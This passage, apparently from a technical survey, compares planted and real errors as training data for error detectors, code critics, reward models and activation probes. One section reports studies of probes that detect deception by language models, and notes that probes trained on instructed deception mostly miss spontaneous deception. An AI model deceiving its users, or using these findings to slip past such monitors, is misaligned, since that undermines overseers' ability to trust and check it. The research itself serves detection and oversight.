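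These figures are discouraging for voting but less so for coverage, which needs only one generator to get an item right. Based on Kohli's averages, a typical model shared about 59% of its errors with any one other model. But all nine models were wrong on only 51 of the 1,000 items, or 14% to 18% of each model's errors. Going from one generator to eight would therefore shrink the shared blind spot by about two thirds or more. This helps only if the correct answers are known; otherwise, nobody can tell which of the eight was right. Some of those 51 items may also be ambiguous ones on which people disagreed.

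Training on one generator's errors can help a model catch another's, though less well. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) trained a model to reject wrong programs. It rejected 91% of those altered in ways it had seen in training, 84% of those altered in new ways, 79% of those from a generator left out of training, and 74% of wrong repairs made by independent systems.

The most direct way to find the target model's errors is to collect them from the model itself, as ANCE does in document search. The target's answers include any errors it shares with any other generator, but the target is poorly suited to labeling them.

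In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared training on a model's own errors with training on planted ones. They trained small scoring models to choose the best of 16 captions written by Qwen3-VL, a multimodal language model. Some were trained on web captions in which a program had changed details such as a colour or number. The captions these models chose mentioned objects that weren't in the picture at least as often as Qwen3-VL's ordinary captions did. Another scoring model was trained on 3,462 pairs of Qwen3-VL's own right and wrong outputs, labelled by automatic checkers. It lowered the rate of captions with absent objects by 5.1 percentage points.

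The scoring model trained on Qwen3-VL's own errors got 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, a standard test for such models, while two trained on planted errors got 66.9% and 68.2%. A developer who chose by benchmark score would have picked the wrong scorer for captions. However, the improvement in captions may be narrow, because the same check for absent objects supplied both the training labels and the final measurement. When choosing answers to questions, the scorer trained on Qwen3-VL's errors did about as well as one trained on planted errors.

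Outside labels matter more as the target model improves. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a test in which a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

A developer can choose between these sources by running the target and several candidate generators on questions with known answers, then comparing them on the questions the target gets wrong. A generator that answers one of these correctly can deliberately write the target's wrong answer and label it as wrong, provided it comes up with that answer. If the generator also gets the question wrong, the label has to come from elsewhere. With 500 questions and a 20% error rate, the target would make about 100 errors. If a generator also got 50 of those questions wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the overlap would run from 40% to 60%, so small differences between generators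 could be due to chance.

Gorbett and colleagues' method can find some shared errors without known answers by testing two models on a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. In their tests, this caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' outputs, after the adjustment for models that answer "true" too often. The method can't detect a shared error when both models consistently accept the same false claim and reject its opposite.

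To find errors that both models make, experts have to check items on which the models agree, although disagreements look like a better use of their time. In the table's example with the larger overlap, the target and generator agree on 81 of the 100 answers, and six of those are wrong. At that rate, a random sample of 200 answers on which they agree would contain about 15 errors that comparing the two models would not reveal.

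## Error detectors trained on planted errors and tested on real ones

News summaries are a good place to compare planted errors with real ones because anyone can check a summary against its article, so the label doesn't depend on what a generator or a target model gets right. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained detectors on planted errors and tested them on mistakes that summarization models had made. Those models are now very old, but the comparison is still one of the most direct.

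### Swapped names and low-ranked paraphrases

Goyal and Durrett planted errors in two ways. First, they used a program to alter correct summaries with simple rules, such as swapping a name, number or pronoun, or adding "not". In one example, it changed the place where a pendant was found from Norfolk to Ohio. Second, they used a model to paraphrase summaries and took its tenth-ranked version, assuming it was more likely than the top one to contain something false. They labelled any new information in that version as an error. These errors are arguably more realistic because the model was meant to keep the meaning, but it made them while paraphrasing rather than summarizing.

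The summaries came from two news datasets. In CNN/Daily Mail, summaries have several sentences and reuse much of the article's wording. In XSum, the first sentence of a BBC article is the summary of the rest, so a model has to condense and reword heavily.

Goyal and Durrett sorted the errors into four groups: entities (names, numbers and dates), events (who did what), other noun phrases, and everything else, such as ungrammatical text. In the first three groups, an error is intrinsic if it garbles information from the article and extrinsic if it adds information that isn't there. On XSum, 60% of the errors made by BART, a summarization model, were extrinsic. On CNN/Daily Mail, only 14% of the summaries contained errors, and most of the errors were events that got mixed up when the model shortened or merged sentences. One summary said two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin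 Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The rules used to plant errors produced event errors almost entirely by swapping pronouns.

The table gives the detectors' accuracy in percent, with correct and incorrect summaries counting equally, so chance is 50%. Each range covers different detector designs. The detectors in the first two rows learned from planted errors in the same dataset as the test.

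| Training data | CNN/Daily Mail, planted | CNN/Daily Mail, real | XSum, planted | XSum, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-made alterations | 94.8–96.4 | 72.3–76.7 | 94.3–96.1 | 50.9–53.6 |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 91.2–97.8 | 64.4–72.1 | 95.9–97.9 | 51.6–54.2 |
| 2,000 XSum summaries marked by people | not reported | at most 55.9 | not reported | 65.6–78.7 |

On XSum, detectors that caught nearly all the planted errors were close to guessing on the real ones.

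Scores on planted errors also poorly predicted which detector would work best on real ones. On CNN/Daily Mail, the detector with the highest planted-error score, 97.8%, got 71.1% on real errors, while one with 95.4% got 76.7%. Each detector was tested on its own kind of planted error, so the planted-error scores aren't strictly comparable, but a developer without real errors would have only those scores to choose by. Planted errors also didn't show when to stop training, because accuracy on them rose steadily while accuracy on real errors fluctuated.

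Training on 2,000 real examples worked much better on XSum than training on 40,000 or more planted ones. Part of the reason could be that people had highlighted the exact words that were wrong in the real examples. The detector that used these highlights scored 78.7%, while the two that used only a label for the whole summary scored 65.6% and 70.9%. But the rule-made alterations also came with exact positions, and the same design scored 51.2% when trained on them.

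Goyal and Durrett also used their best detector to reduce errors. They ran it on XSum's reference summaries and trained BART to ignore the words the detector flagged as unsupported. Human judges rated 46.5% of the resulting summaries as factual, compared with 37.4% after ordinary training, though the test covered only 50 articles.

### Why matching one task doesn't match the next

The detector trained on real XSum errors scored only 55.9% on CNN/Daily Mail, while the one trained on rule-made alterations scored 76.7%. Crude planted errors from the task being tested were therefore better training data than real errors from a different task.

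The likely cause is that summarizers learn their errors from their training data. About three quarters of XSum's reference summaries contain something the article doesn't support, so a model trained on them learns to add information. CNN/Daily Mail's references are more reliable, and models trained on them make most of their errors when compressing the article, so a detector trained to find added information has little to find.

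Changing the model mattered much less than changing the task. Within XSum, Goyal and Durrett compared detectors trained with and without examples from the summarizer under test. Across four summarizers, leaving out those examples changed accuracy by between −2.6 and +2.7 points. But all four summarizers were trained on the same summaries, which would tend to give them the same errors. Current general-purpose models differ in their training data and in the tasks people give them, so a developer would have to check whether one model's errors can substitute for another's.

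Matching the types and overall rate of real errors isn't enough either. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, inspected 100 model-written summaries and planted the four most common types of error: wrong entities, numbers, dates and pronouns. They put errors in 30% of their training summaries to match an estimate of the real rate. The resulting corrector restored the original text exactly for 62% of planted errors, but fixed only 11 of 62 real faulty summaries, or 18% (95% confidence interval 10% to 29%). It changed 95% of the summaries with planted errors but only 19 of the 62 with real ones.

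One of its failures involved a summary stating that 147 people, including 142 students, were in critical condition after an attack, when 147 had died and 19 were in critical condition. The corrector changed only the first number, producing "19 people, including 142 students". This is a number error, like the planted ones, but changing one number was always enough to repair a planted error and couldn't repair this one. If errors are grouped by the fix they need, the planted set didn't include this type.

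### Attempts to make planted errors realistic

Two 2022 papers tried to get closer to real errors, one by changing how errors were written and the other by looking at their mix. *SESCORE2* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2022) aimed to score machine translations without collecting human ratings. To damage a correct sentence, its method finds similar sentences in a large collection, picks one, lists the edits that would turn the original into it, and applies up to five of them. For example, "I like dogs" might become "I like cats" because a similar sentence mentions cats.

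The method also estimates how serious each error is. For a changed word, a language model takes as input the source sentence and the damaged translation with that word hidden. If the model gives the word a probability below 0.1, the error counts as major and deducts five points. Otherwise it counts as minor and deducts one. The metric learns to predict the total.

Xu and colleagues tested the metric on real outputs from translation, speech translation, data description and dialogue systems. Its average Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.279, so, ignoring ties, it put about 64% of pairs in the same order as people did. BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, scored 0.278, and an earlier version of the method, which used language models to generate the errors, scored 0.246. The correlation was more than twice as high when the inserted or substituted words came from similar sentences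 as when they were random.

This is a clear success for planted errors, although the baseline was weak. Further training on human ratings of news translations then raised the correlation on news from 0.287 to 0.312 but lowered it on TED talks from 0.265 to 0.229, the same trade-off as in summarization.

Bannihatti Kumar, whose classifier for plausible grammar mistakes is discussed in the second section, also tested whether the mix of errors matters. Grammar correctors trained on two model-made sets with the wrong mix scored 14.0 and 15.1 on text from a new domain. One trained on a set with nearly the right mix scored 46.1. But people had annotated that set, and it came from the same domain as the test, so either of those differences, or the mix itself, could explain the gap.

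In that experiment, keeping only plausible errors raised the share of punctuation errors in one set from 30% to 52%. Selecting plausible errors one at a time can therefore substantially change the mix of error types.

In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT and GPT-4 insert six types of error into passages based on Wikipedia. ChatGPT could insert simple types, such as wrong entities, but it struggled to write plausible errors of subtler types and confused the types when asked for several at once. The researchers therefore had the models insert one type at a time and used GPT-4 for most of the subtler ones. They trained a detector called FAVA, which also looks up relevant documents, on the 35,074 resulting passages.

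The planted types were about equally common, but the real ones were not. Entity errors made up 56% of the errors in Llama 2 70B's answers and only 21% of the planted ones. On the second section's measure of matching proportions, where 1 is perfect, the planted errors score 0.61 against Llama 2 70B's. (The paper's appendix gives a rather different mix for the human-marked errors as a whole, but the score against that mix is also 0.61.)

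Although FAVA was trained on planted errors, it still worked fairly well on real answers. When detecting whether a sentence contained any error, it had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 79.6 on ChatGPT's answers and 80.3 on Llama 2 70B's. ChatGPT with the same kind of document search scored 64.8 and 72.8. FAVA was much worse at naming the type of error, averaging 48.1 and 47.2, and it scored 16.7 on entirely invented things in ChatGPT's answers. The paper gives no score on held-out planted errors, so the size of any drop on real ones is unknown.

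### When the real test is missing

Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, tested error detectors on travel summaries and descriptions at Expedia. They had too few real errors to study, so they had GPT-4o plant some, then used planted errors both to tune a detector and to score it. In one case, GPT-4o added that a booking price was "roughly equivalent to the cost of a new iPhone 14", which a travel summarizer is unlikely to write. Tuning improved the detector's scores on planted errors, but this doesn't show that it would catch more of the errors that reach travellers.

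Collecting real errors takes a lot of reading. In *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), experts checked 1,161 peer reviews of papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference and found 20 false or unsupported claims about the papers. At that rate, finding 100 such claims would mean checking about 5,800 reviews.

Lin and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-32B, plant errors in human-written reviews to create training data. They first built a detailed tree of error types and matched each type to sentences where it would sound natural, so that number errors went into comments on experiments rather than on clarity. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B as a detector, using planted errors in reviews from a different conference, ICLR.

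The detector found all 20 real errors. This is among the best results for planted training data, and an origin shortcut is unlikely to explain it, because the detector had to find people's mistakes in text that people wrote, where recognizing a model's edits wouldn't have helped. In a separate test, errors planted by two other models changed its F1 by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average.

False alarms are a bigger problem. The detector flagged about 250 of the reviews without errors (22.1%), or roughly 13 for every real error. On planted errors, a version trained on NeurIPS reviews had a false-alarm rate of about 4%, estimated from its precision and recall. The correct reviews in the planted test were easier, because the researchers kept only those that agreed with the final assessment of the paper. Some false alarms on real reviews came from reviewers quoting the papers' own exaggerated claims.

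With only 20 errors, the true detection rate could be as low as 84%. The errors were also human reviewers' mistakes, so the result doesn't show how the detector would do on reviews that a language model wrote.

### Where current detectors stand

On the planted errors in HalluPeer, four existing fact-checking tools judged whole reviews correctly about 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. GPT-5.2 was right 58% of the time, and the fine-tuned detector 90%. The detector's lead is partly due to training on the same kind of planted error, but Lin and colleagues report that fine-tuning also greatly improved detection of real errors.

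*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compared several families of detectors on the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B, and none was best on every benchmark. Detectors that look for signs of uncertainty, such as answers that change between attempts, do poorly when a model has learned something false and repeats it consistently. The most direct way to catch such an error is to compare the answer with outside evidence. This fits the earlier finding that having a second model check the answers helped least with factual recall.

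Other detectors use activation probes like those in the previous section. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes on real model errors, and the probes also worked well on other models' outputs. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that detectors based on internal activity did poorly on new datasets. These findings and the XSum results suggest that a change of task often hurts detectors more than a change of model.

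### Probes that learn from scripted examples

Researchers also train probes to monitor model behavior, mostly on scripted examples. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on conversations from four language models. One set of probes judged whether a reply followed the user's instruction. The test covered six kinds of failure, such as refusing a harmless request or contradicting a supplied document. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

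With the same detailed prompt and 590 examples, these probes scored between 0.71 and 0.93, depending on which model wrote the examples. Checkervarty also trained probes for three monitoring tasks on one kind of conversation at a time. With generated examples, scores levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96 as more were added. Training on examples from the same source as the test data raised scores to between 0.99 and 1.00.

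However, some of the failures in those source examples were artificial, either refusals written from a template or paraphrases of an earlier reply put in the wrong place. A probe might learn these patterns instead of the failure itself, so the gap may overstate the advantage of real data.

Probes trained on one kind of generated instruction failure scored 0.80 on the other generated kinds. The same check gave only 0.59 with examples from the test's sources. Those sets were somewhat smaller, which may explain part of the drop, but the generated failures also seem to have resembled each other more than the failures from the test's sources did. A developer who checked a probe by holding out one type of planted error would have overestimated how well it generalized.

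A study of deception makes a similar comparison, although a deceptive reply isn't a sincere error. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B a fact and a scenario, then asked about the fact. Some prompts instructed the model to deceive, and in others the scenario only gave it a reason to. Luikham trained probes on each kind of deception and tested them on both.

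| Training examples | Test examples | Honest or deceptive | Inventions identified | Omissions identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89% | 16% | 39% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93% | 93% | 77% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98% | 100% | 92% |

When the probe only had to tell whether a reply was deceptive, training on scripted data lowered its score by just four points, though the 89% comes from the best of several ways to train it. When it also had to tell an invention from an omission, scripted data was nearly useless, while training on spontaneous examples worked well for both scripted and spontaneous deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect it also detects the more obvious kind. A language model labeled the spontaneous examples and agreed with a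 human rater about 85% of the time. All the results are for one model.

Other tests of lie detectors gave mixed results. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector that was nearly perfect on instructed deception missed most of the spontaneous cases, which the paper describes as subtle. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes, which differ mainly in their training data, and found failures when models play a role. *Telling FIBS* (2026), however, reports that its probes detect sabotage and unspoken deception. Their training set had 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, about three quarters of them synthetic. Variety in the training data may matter more than whether each example is natural, but these papers used different tests, so it's too early to tell.

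### Testing one detector on both kinds of error

We can't learn much by comparing one detector's published score on planted errors with another's score on real ones. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) shows that a single prediction about which words are wrong can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on how annotators marked the error and which measure the test uses. The paper also mistakenly lists FAVA's benchmark among those with planted errors. The benchmark consists of real model answers, and only FAVA's training data contains planted errors.

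An informative test runs the same detector, with the same threshold and measure, on held-out planted errors and on real errors from several current models. Most of the 2026 experiments above used models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 or Qwen3 families, so they provide little evidence about the errors of the strongest models now in use. The test also needs correct items as they occur in practice, because false alarms hurt the performance of HalluPeer's detector more than missed errors did.

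The results should stay separate for each model and task, because an average could hide a failure as complete as the one on XSum. Each model and task therefore needs its own sample of real errors.

A developer who can't find enough real errors can create conditions that make models err more often, instead of writing the errors. Belikova and Rykov describe PsiloQA, a dataset whose makers withheld the text that models needed to answer each question. The models made things up, so nobody had to decide in advance what the mistakes would look like. The mix of errors is still artificial, because too many of them come from missing information. For a medical search assistant, withholding the dosage table would produce plenty of invented doses but few cases where the model had the table and read the wrong row.

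## Code and reasoning: when matching the errors and learning from them come apart

In arithmetic, puzzles and code, a program can often check each answer, so researchers can easily collect real errors and measure how closely planted ones resemble them. Two experiments suggest that, contrary to expectation, a closer match does not make better training data. In one, researchers used hand-written rules to plant errors almost identical to those small models make, but training on them helped little. In the other, people planted bugs that differed from a model's natural ones, and a critic trained with the planted bugs did better on both planted and natural bugs than critics trained without them.

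### Errors planted by rules

In the first experiment of *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues used four-digit multiplication and four-by-four sudoku to test three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. They trained one copy of each model only on correct solutions and another on the mixture described in the first section, which included planted errors with corrections. The loss excluded the wrong steps, so the second copy learned to point out and correct errors but not to make them.

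The researchers designed the multiplication errors by reading the mistakes of two models trained on correct solutions and writing six rules to imitate those mistakes. Half of the errors they planted in additions were carrying mistakes, such as giving 9,872 + 86,380 as 106,252 instead of 96,252.

To measure the match, they collected 100 solutions in which a model trained on correct examples had made an error, cut each one off just before the wrong step, and used the rules to generate 10,000 wrong versions of that step. These included the model's error, digit for digit, in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama. For about 70% of Qwen's errors and 30% of Gemma's, the rules had more than a 15% chance of producing the exact error in a single try. In the second section's terms, presence was nearly complete, and for Qwen the proportions were probably quite good too.

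Training on the planted errors raised multiplication accuracy by less than 5 points for every model. Sudoku accuracy rose by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama but did not rise for Gemma.

To find out why, the researchers gave the trained models partial solutions that ended in an error. Some errors were planted, and others came from the sibling model that had trained only on correct solutions. In multiplication, Gemma flagged 83% of the planted errors but only 20% of its sibling's. Qwen flagged 100% of the planted errors and 78% of its sibling's, but the share it corrected was 99% for planted errors and 40% for its sibling's. On sudoku, Qwen flagged 94% of the planted errors and 8% of its sibling's. The researchers did not measure coverage for sudoku, so this gap may have arisen because the planted errors were unlike the real ones.

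### Why did such a close match not help?

Wu and colleagues argue that real errors depend on context. A model makes carrying mistakes on particular sums, whereas the rules inserted errors at random steps, most of which a model as accurate as Qwen would have got right.

This means a model could learn a shortcut, which is to flag any step that differs from the one it would have written. It would catch nearly every error planted in an easy sum, where its own answer would be different, but miss its own errors because they match what it would have written. The coverage test couldn't reveal this problem because it measured whether the rules could produce a given error at a given step, not how often the training data had an error on a sum that the model would get wrong.

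Some of Qwen's behaviour fits this explanation. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a real multiplication error, it wrote the same wrong step again. The paper's discussion says that models almost always repeat an error they notice but don't fix. That seems too strong, because Qwen noticed but didn't fix 38% of its sibling's errors and repeated at most 15%.

Difficulty could also explain much of the result. The sibling's errors fall on sums that these models find hard, and correcting an error means doing the sum that the sibling got wrong. Checking a sum is about as hard as doing it, so even a model that had learned to check its work might fail. The researchers added sudoku for this reason, since a sudoku move is easy to check against the rules, and Qwen still missed nearly all the real errors there. But they did not measure coverage for sudoku, so neither task has both a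 proven match and answers that are easy to check.

*Self-Correction Bench* suggests another cause. It argues that models inherit their failure to correct their own output from the human demonstrations in their training data. That probably doesn't explain the gap here, because the planted errors and the sibling's errors both appeared as part of the model's own solution, and the training data included plenty of corrections.

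To separate the shortcut from difficulty, the researchers could plant a different wrong answer at the steps where the sibling erred. If the model flagged the planted answers, it would be missing the real errors because it would give the same wrong answers itself. If it missed the planted answers too, the explanation would be that the sums are hard.

### Bugs planted by people

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also ran a critic model on the edited code and aimed for bugs that it missed at least once in three tries, so that they would be hard for a model similar to the one in training.

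The contractors then rated several critiques of the edited code. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

McAleese and colleagues compared the planted bugs with natural ones, which ChatGPT had made itself and human raters had caught. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find, which the paper lists as a key limitation. Even so, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time on natural bugs, compared with over 80% on planted ones. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both kinds, but GPT-4 rather than people judged that comparison, and the paper gives no figures for it.

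The likely reason is that a known bug makes the ratings more reliable. Without one, a contractor has to decide whether an obscure complaint about the code is true and whether the critique missed something worse. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they agreed much more when the code had a planted bug with a description, and more still on whether a critique mentioned that bug.

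Better agreement can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose, hypothetically, that a rater picks the better critique 80% of the time when the bug is known and 60% when it isn't. A majority vote of 17 raters without the known bug would then be about as reliable as a single rater who has it.

The two experiments used planted errors for different purposes, which helps reconcile their results. Wu and colleagues used them to teach a model how to react to errors, so it mattered whether they resembled the ones the model would meet later. OpenAI used them mainly to get trustworthy ratings. Its critic wrote its own critiques, and raters could check those critiques against the planted bug.

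The mismatch still hurt CriticGPT, which learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Before OpenAI added a search procedure that made it comment on more parts of the code, its critiques of natural bugs could be less complete than ordinary ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues, however, attribute this partly to CriticGPT being more cautious and having less training.

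People who plant bugs may also overlook mistakes that programmers rarely make. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) groups 333 bugs from three older models into ten patterns, one of which is adding a step that the prompt didn't request. For example, Codex sorted a list of flags when the task was only to return them.

The natural bugs in the CriticGPT tests were also ones that people had already noticed. OpenAI gathered some evidence about unnoticed errors by running the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, another contractor agreed 24% of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Contractors without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers rated flawless. This comparison favors the critic because the 24% covers only answers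 in which it had reported a problem. On hard programming-contest problems, an early version of the critic did not significantly help people tell a correct solution from a faulty one.

### Could the critic just detect the editing?

If the planted bugs had left obvious traces, CriticGPT could have learned to detect those traces instead of the bugs themselves. To check, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether code had been tampered with. Small models did poorly, and larger ones did steadily better.

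The small models' failure shows that the edits left no very simple cue. The larger models' success is harder to interpret because the tampered code also contains bugs, so a classifier could succeed by recognizing either the editing or the bug. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time, so they can't have depended entirely on whatever cue the classifier was using.

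### Wrong completions written by frontier models

Neither experiment used a language model to write the errors. Wu and colleagues tried it briefly, but the generated text often labelled the mistake as one, or the mistake was implausible. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, had a similar problem with an early prompt, which produced invented names beginning with "Fake" or "Bogus". They improved the prompt and used three OpenAI models to write about 2.5 million wrong completions for gaps in real code. Each completion contained an invented method, argument or import, or an undefined variable.

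They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model of the kind used for autocomplete. On Delulu, their own benchmark of the same four error types, the share of completions that exactly matched the developer's code rose by 18.8 percentage points.

The model-written wrong completions didn't directly contribute to that gain, because the main run fine-tuned only on the developers' correct code and didn't use the wrong completions to select examples by difficulty. Two other runs trained on both the correct and the wrong completions. The better one, which used ORPO, scored 62.4%, 0.7 points above the 61.7% from training on correct code alone. The other used DPO and scored 24.2%, well below the model before fine-tuning.

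Part of the gain came from learning when to stop, because the untrained model often wrote a correct line and then kept going. Erfanian and colleagues therefore also scored each completion after cutting it to the length of the right answer. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's percentage of exact matches. SAFIM is a general test of filling gaps in code.

| Test | Before training | After | Before, cut to length | After, cut to length |
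|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delulu | 42.9 | 61.7 | 48.8 | 61.8 |
| SAFIM, control flow | 4.8 | 39.2 | 7.6 | 39.3 |
| SAFIM, code blocks | 12.4 | 26.3 | 30.1 | 26.3 |
| SAFIM, code blocks (second version) | 13.4 | 32.9 | 37.6 | 32.9 |
| Real additions on GitHub | 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 4.4 |

With the cut, the gain on Delulu shrinks to 13 points, and training makes the model worse at writing code blocks. On real additions from GitHub, the model improves by four points but still matches the developer's code less than 5% of the time. That test is strict, since many of the additions are long and could be written in several ways. Erfanian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not collect their errors from models in use and that their four error types don't cover all real errors.

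The researchers also tested whether difficulty matters. Three smaller models labeled each wrong completion as correct or incorrect, and the completions were sorted into easy, medium and hard training sets of 5,000 examples by how many of the models labeled them correct. Training on the correct code from the easy, medium and hard sets gave scores of 32.7%, 37.4% and 37.7% on Delulu. Harder examples seem to be better, but all three scores are below the 42.9% the model scored before this training.

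Even the ordering of the three sets is doubtful. In another experiment, 5,000 examples drawn at random from the same pool gave 18.7%. A random sample should score near the three sets, so something other than difficulty must have shifted the results by at least 14 points. With about 16,600 examples per set, the three difficulty levels scored within a point of each other.

### Bugs made on purpose and by accident

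The difference between deliberate and sincere errors is easier to test with coding agents, which are language models that edit whole projects and run the tests. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to produce both kinds of error. For deliberate errors, they instructed it to add a subtle bug to a working project. For sincere errors, they asked it to add a feature without breaking anything and kept the cases where an existing test then failed.

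They had Claude repair the bugs and trained Qwen3-32B on Claude's successful repairs. Qwen3-32B had already been trained on 5,621 repairs of older kinds of bugs, and each condition added about 1,200 more. The scores are the percentage of the 500 real GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified that it solved, averaged over three runs.

| Bugs in the added training data | Score |
|---|---|
| None added | 49.9 |
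| Deliberate bugs by Claude | 49.9 |
| Bugs from rules and model rewrites of existing code | 50.5 |
| Human edits, reversed | 50.7 |
| Accidental bugs by Claude | 51.9 |

Accidental bugs did best, but their lead over deliberate ones was only about ten of the 500 issues. With a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, adding the accidental bugs lowered the score slightly, from 41.1% to 40.4%. Reinforcement learning on the same bugs raised it to 42.2%. These results only weakly suggest that accidental bugs are more useful.

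Sonwane and colleagues think accidental bugs helped because they resemble human ones. When a language model sorted the bugs into categories, the accidental ones had a mix similar to that in real projects, while most deliberate ones involved faulty bookkeeping or data changed by mistake. But the prompt for deliberate bugs had suggested faults like these, such as altering nested data or sharing an object between operations. The skewed mix may therefore reflect the prompt more than the range of bugs Claude can write.

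The deliberate bugs are closer in size to those in SWE-bench Verified. The average change that introduced an accidental bug was 4,376 tokens long and touched 4.2 files, compared with 435 tokens and 1.3 files for deliberate bugs and 394 tokens and 1.2 files for SWE-bench Verified. Accidental bugs were also harder. Claude fixed 41% of them and 55% of the deliberate ones, so the small advantage of accidental bugs could come from either their difficulty or their realism.

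Testing on real bugs is essential, but a model can still do well on them by using shortcuts. In *RXSynth*, Eslamloo and Roy (2026) had language models write 4,275 pairs of buggy and repaired Java methods, modelled on 170 real pairs. They trained two small encoders on these to pick out the buggy version, then tested them on real pairs. The encoders were right 70% and 75% of the time, which looks like good transfer from model-written bugs to real ones.

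A rule that always picks the shorter version as the buggy one was right 85% of the time, because most repairs add code, such as a check for a missing value. On the 36 real pairs where the repair added no code, the encoders did about as well as chance. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no such training, got over 94% of those pairs right. The length cue works on both real and planted bugs, so a developer who looked only at the overall score on real bugs would not have discovered it.

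### Checking reasoning one step at a time

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of just the final answer. Training one requires examples with the wrong step marked, which planted errors provide automatically. *StructReward* (2026) gives another reason to plant errors: a naturally wrong solution may contain several that affect each other. Its method takes a correct solution from the model in training and has a stronger model rewrite exactly one step.

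All the other steps stay the same, which might create a new cue. If step 3 now gives 12 but step 4 still uses the original 15, a checker can find the planted error just by noticing the mismatch. In a real solution, step 4 would usually use the 12.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, avoid this by taking a logical argument that a program has proved, corrupting one step by rule, and deriving the later steps from the corrupted one. For most types of error, the program also confirms that the wrong step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, which removes false negatives. A language model then rewrites the argument in ordinary prose.

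Llama 3.1 8B's average score on seven logic tests rose from 0.528 to 0.591 when a reward model trained on this data chose the best of eight answers. The training transferred only weakly to real mathematical errors. On ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first error in a model's solution or confirm that there is none, the F1 score rose from 4.1 out of 100 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and 19.2 with 20,000. Chi and Wang say that their templates may not cover the errors models make in open-ended reasoning. The move from logic to mathematics probably also lowered the score.

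In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got better results by starting from real errors. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the generator, to turn correct steps into wrong ones, using pairs of right and wrong steps that people had labelled in model-written solutions. They trained another copy as the critic. The two then played a game in which the generator won if the critic judged its wrong step to be correct.

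To check that a rewritten step was wrong, the researchers had a solver finish the problem several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one. They kept the pair only if the solver succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the rewrite. This method requires a known final answer, but nobody has to label the step. It also excludes errors that the solver notices and recovers from.

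On ProcessBench steps, half of them right and half wrong, the critic's score (a different measure from Chi and Wang's F1) rose from 70.8% after training on human labels to 77.7% after two rounds of the game. Scores on two other sets of human-labelled steps rose by about five points each. Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On DeltaBench, which has long solutions from reasoning models, the share of correct steps that the critic accepted rose from 46% to 68%, but the share of wrong steps it caught fell from 64% to 53%. A developer who mainly wants to catch errors might prefer the critic from before the game.

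The generator and critic also had to be fairly evenly matched. When the generator fooled the critic only 13% of the time, training on the results lowered the ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the critic overfitted to the easy examples. Pairing the same generator with an earlier critic, which it fooled 33% of the time, produced data that raised the score to 77.7%.

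### Training on the target's own errors

Wu and colleagues' results suggest a remedy in which the model trains on its own errors. These occur in the right places and proportions, and new ones can replace them as the model changes, as with ANCE's negatives in document search. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) does something similar for coding agents. One agent plants bugs and another tries to fix them. When a repair fails, the resulting broken code becomes a new bug to train on. The bug-planting agent gets less reward for bugs that the other agent fixes almost always or almost never.

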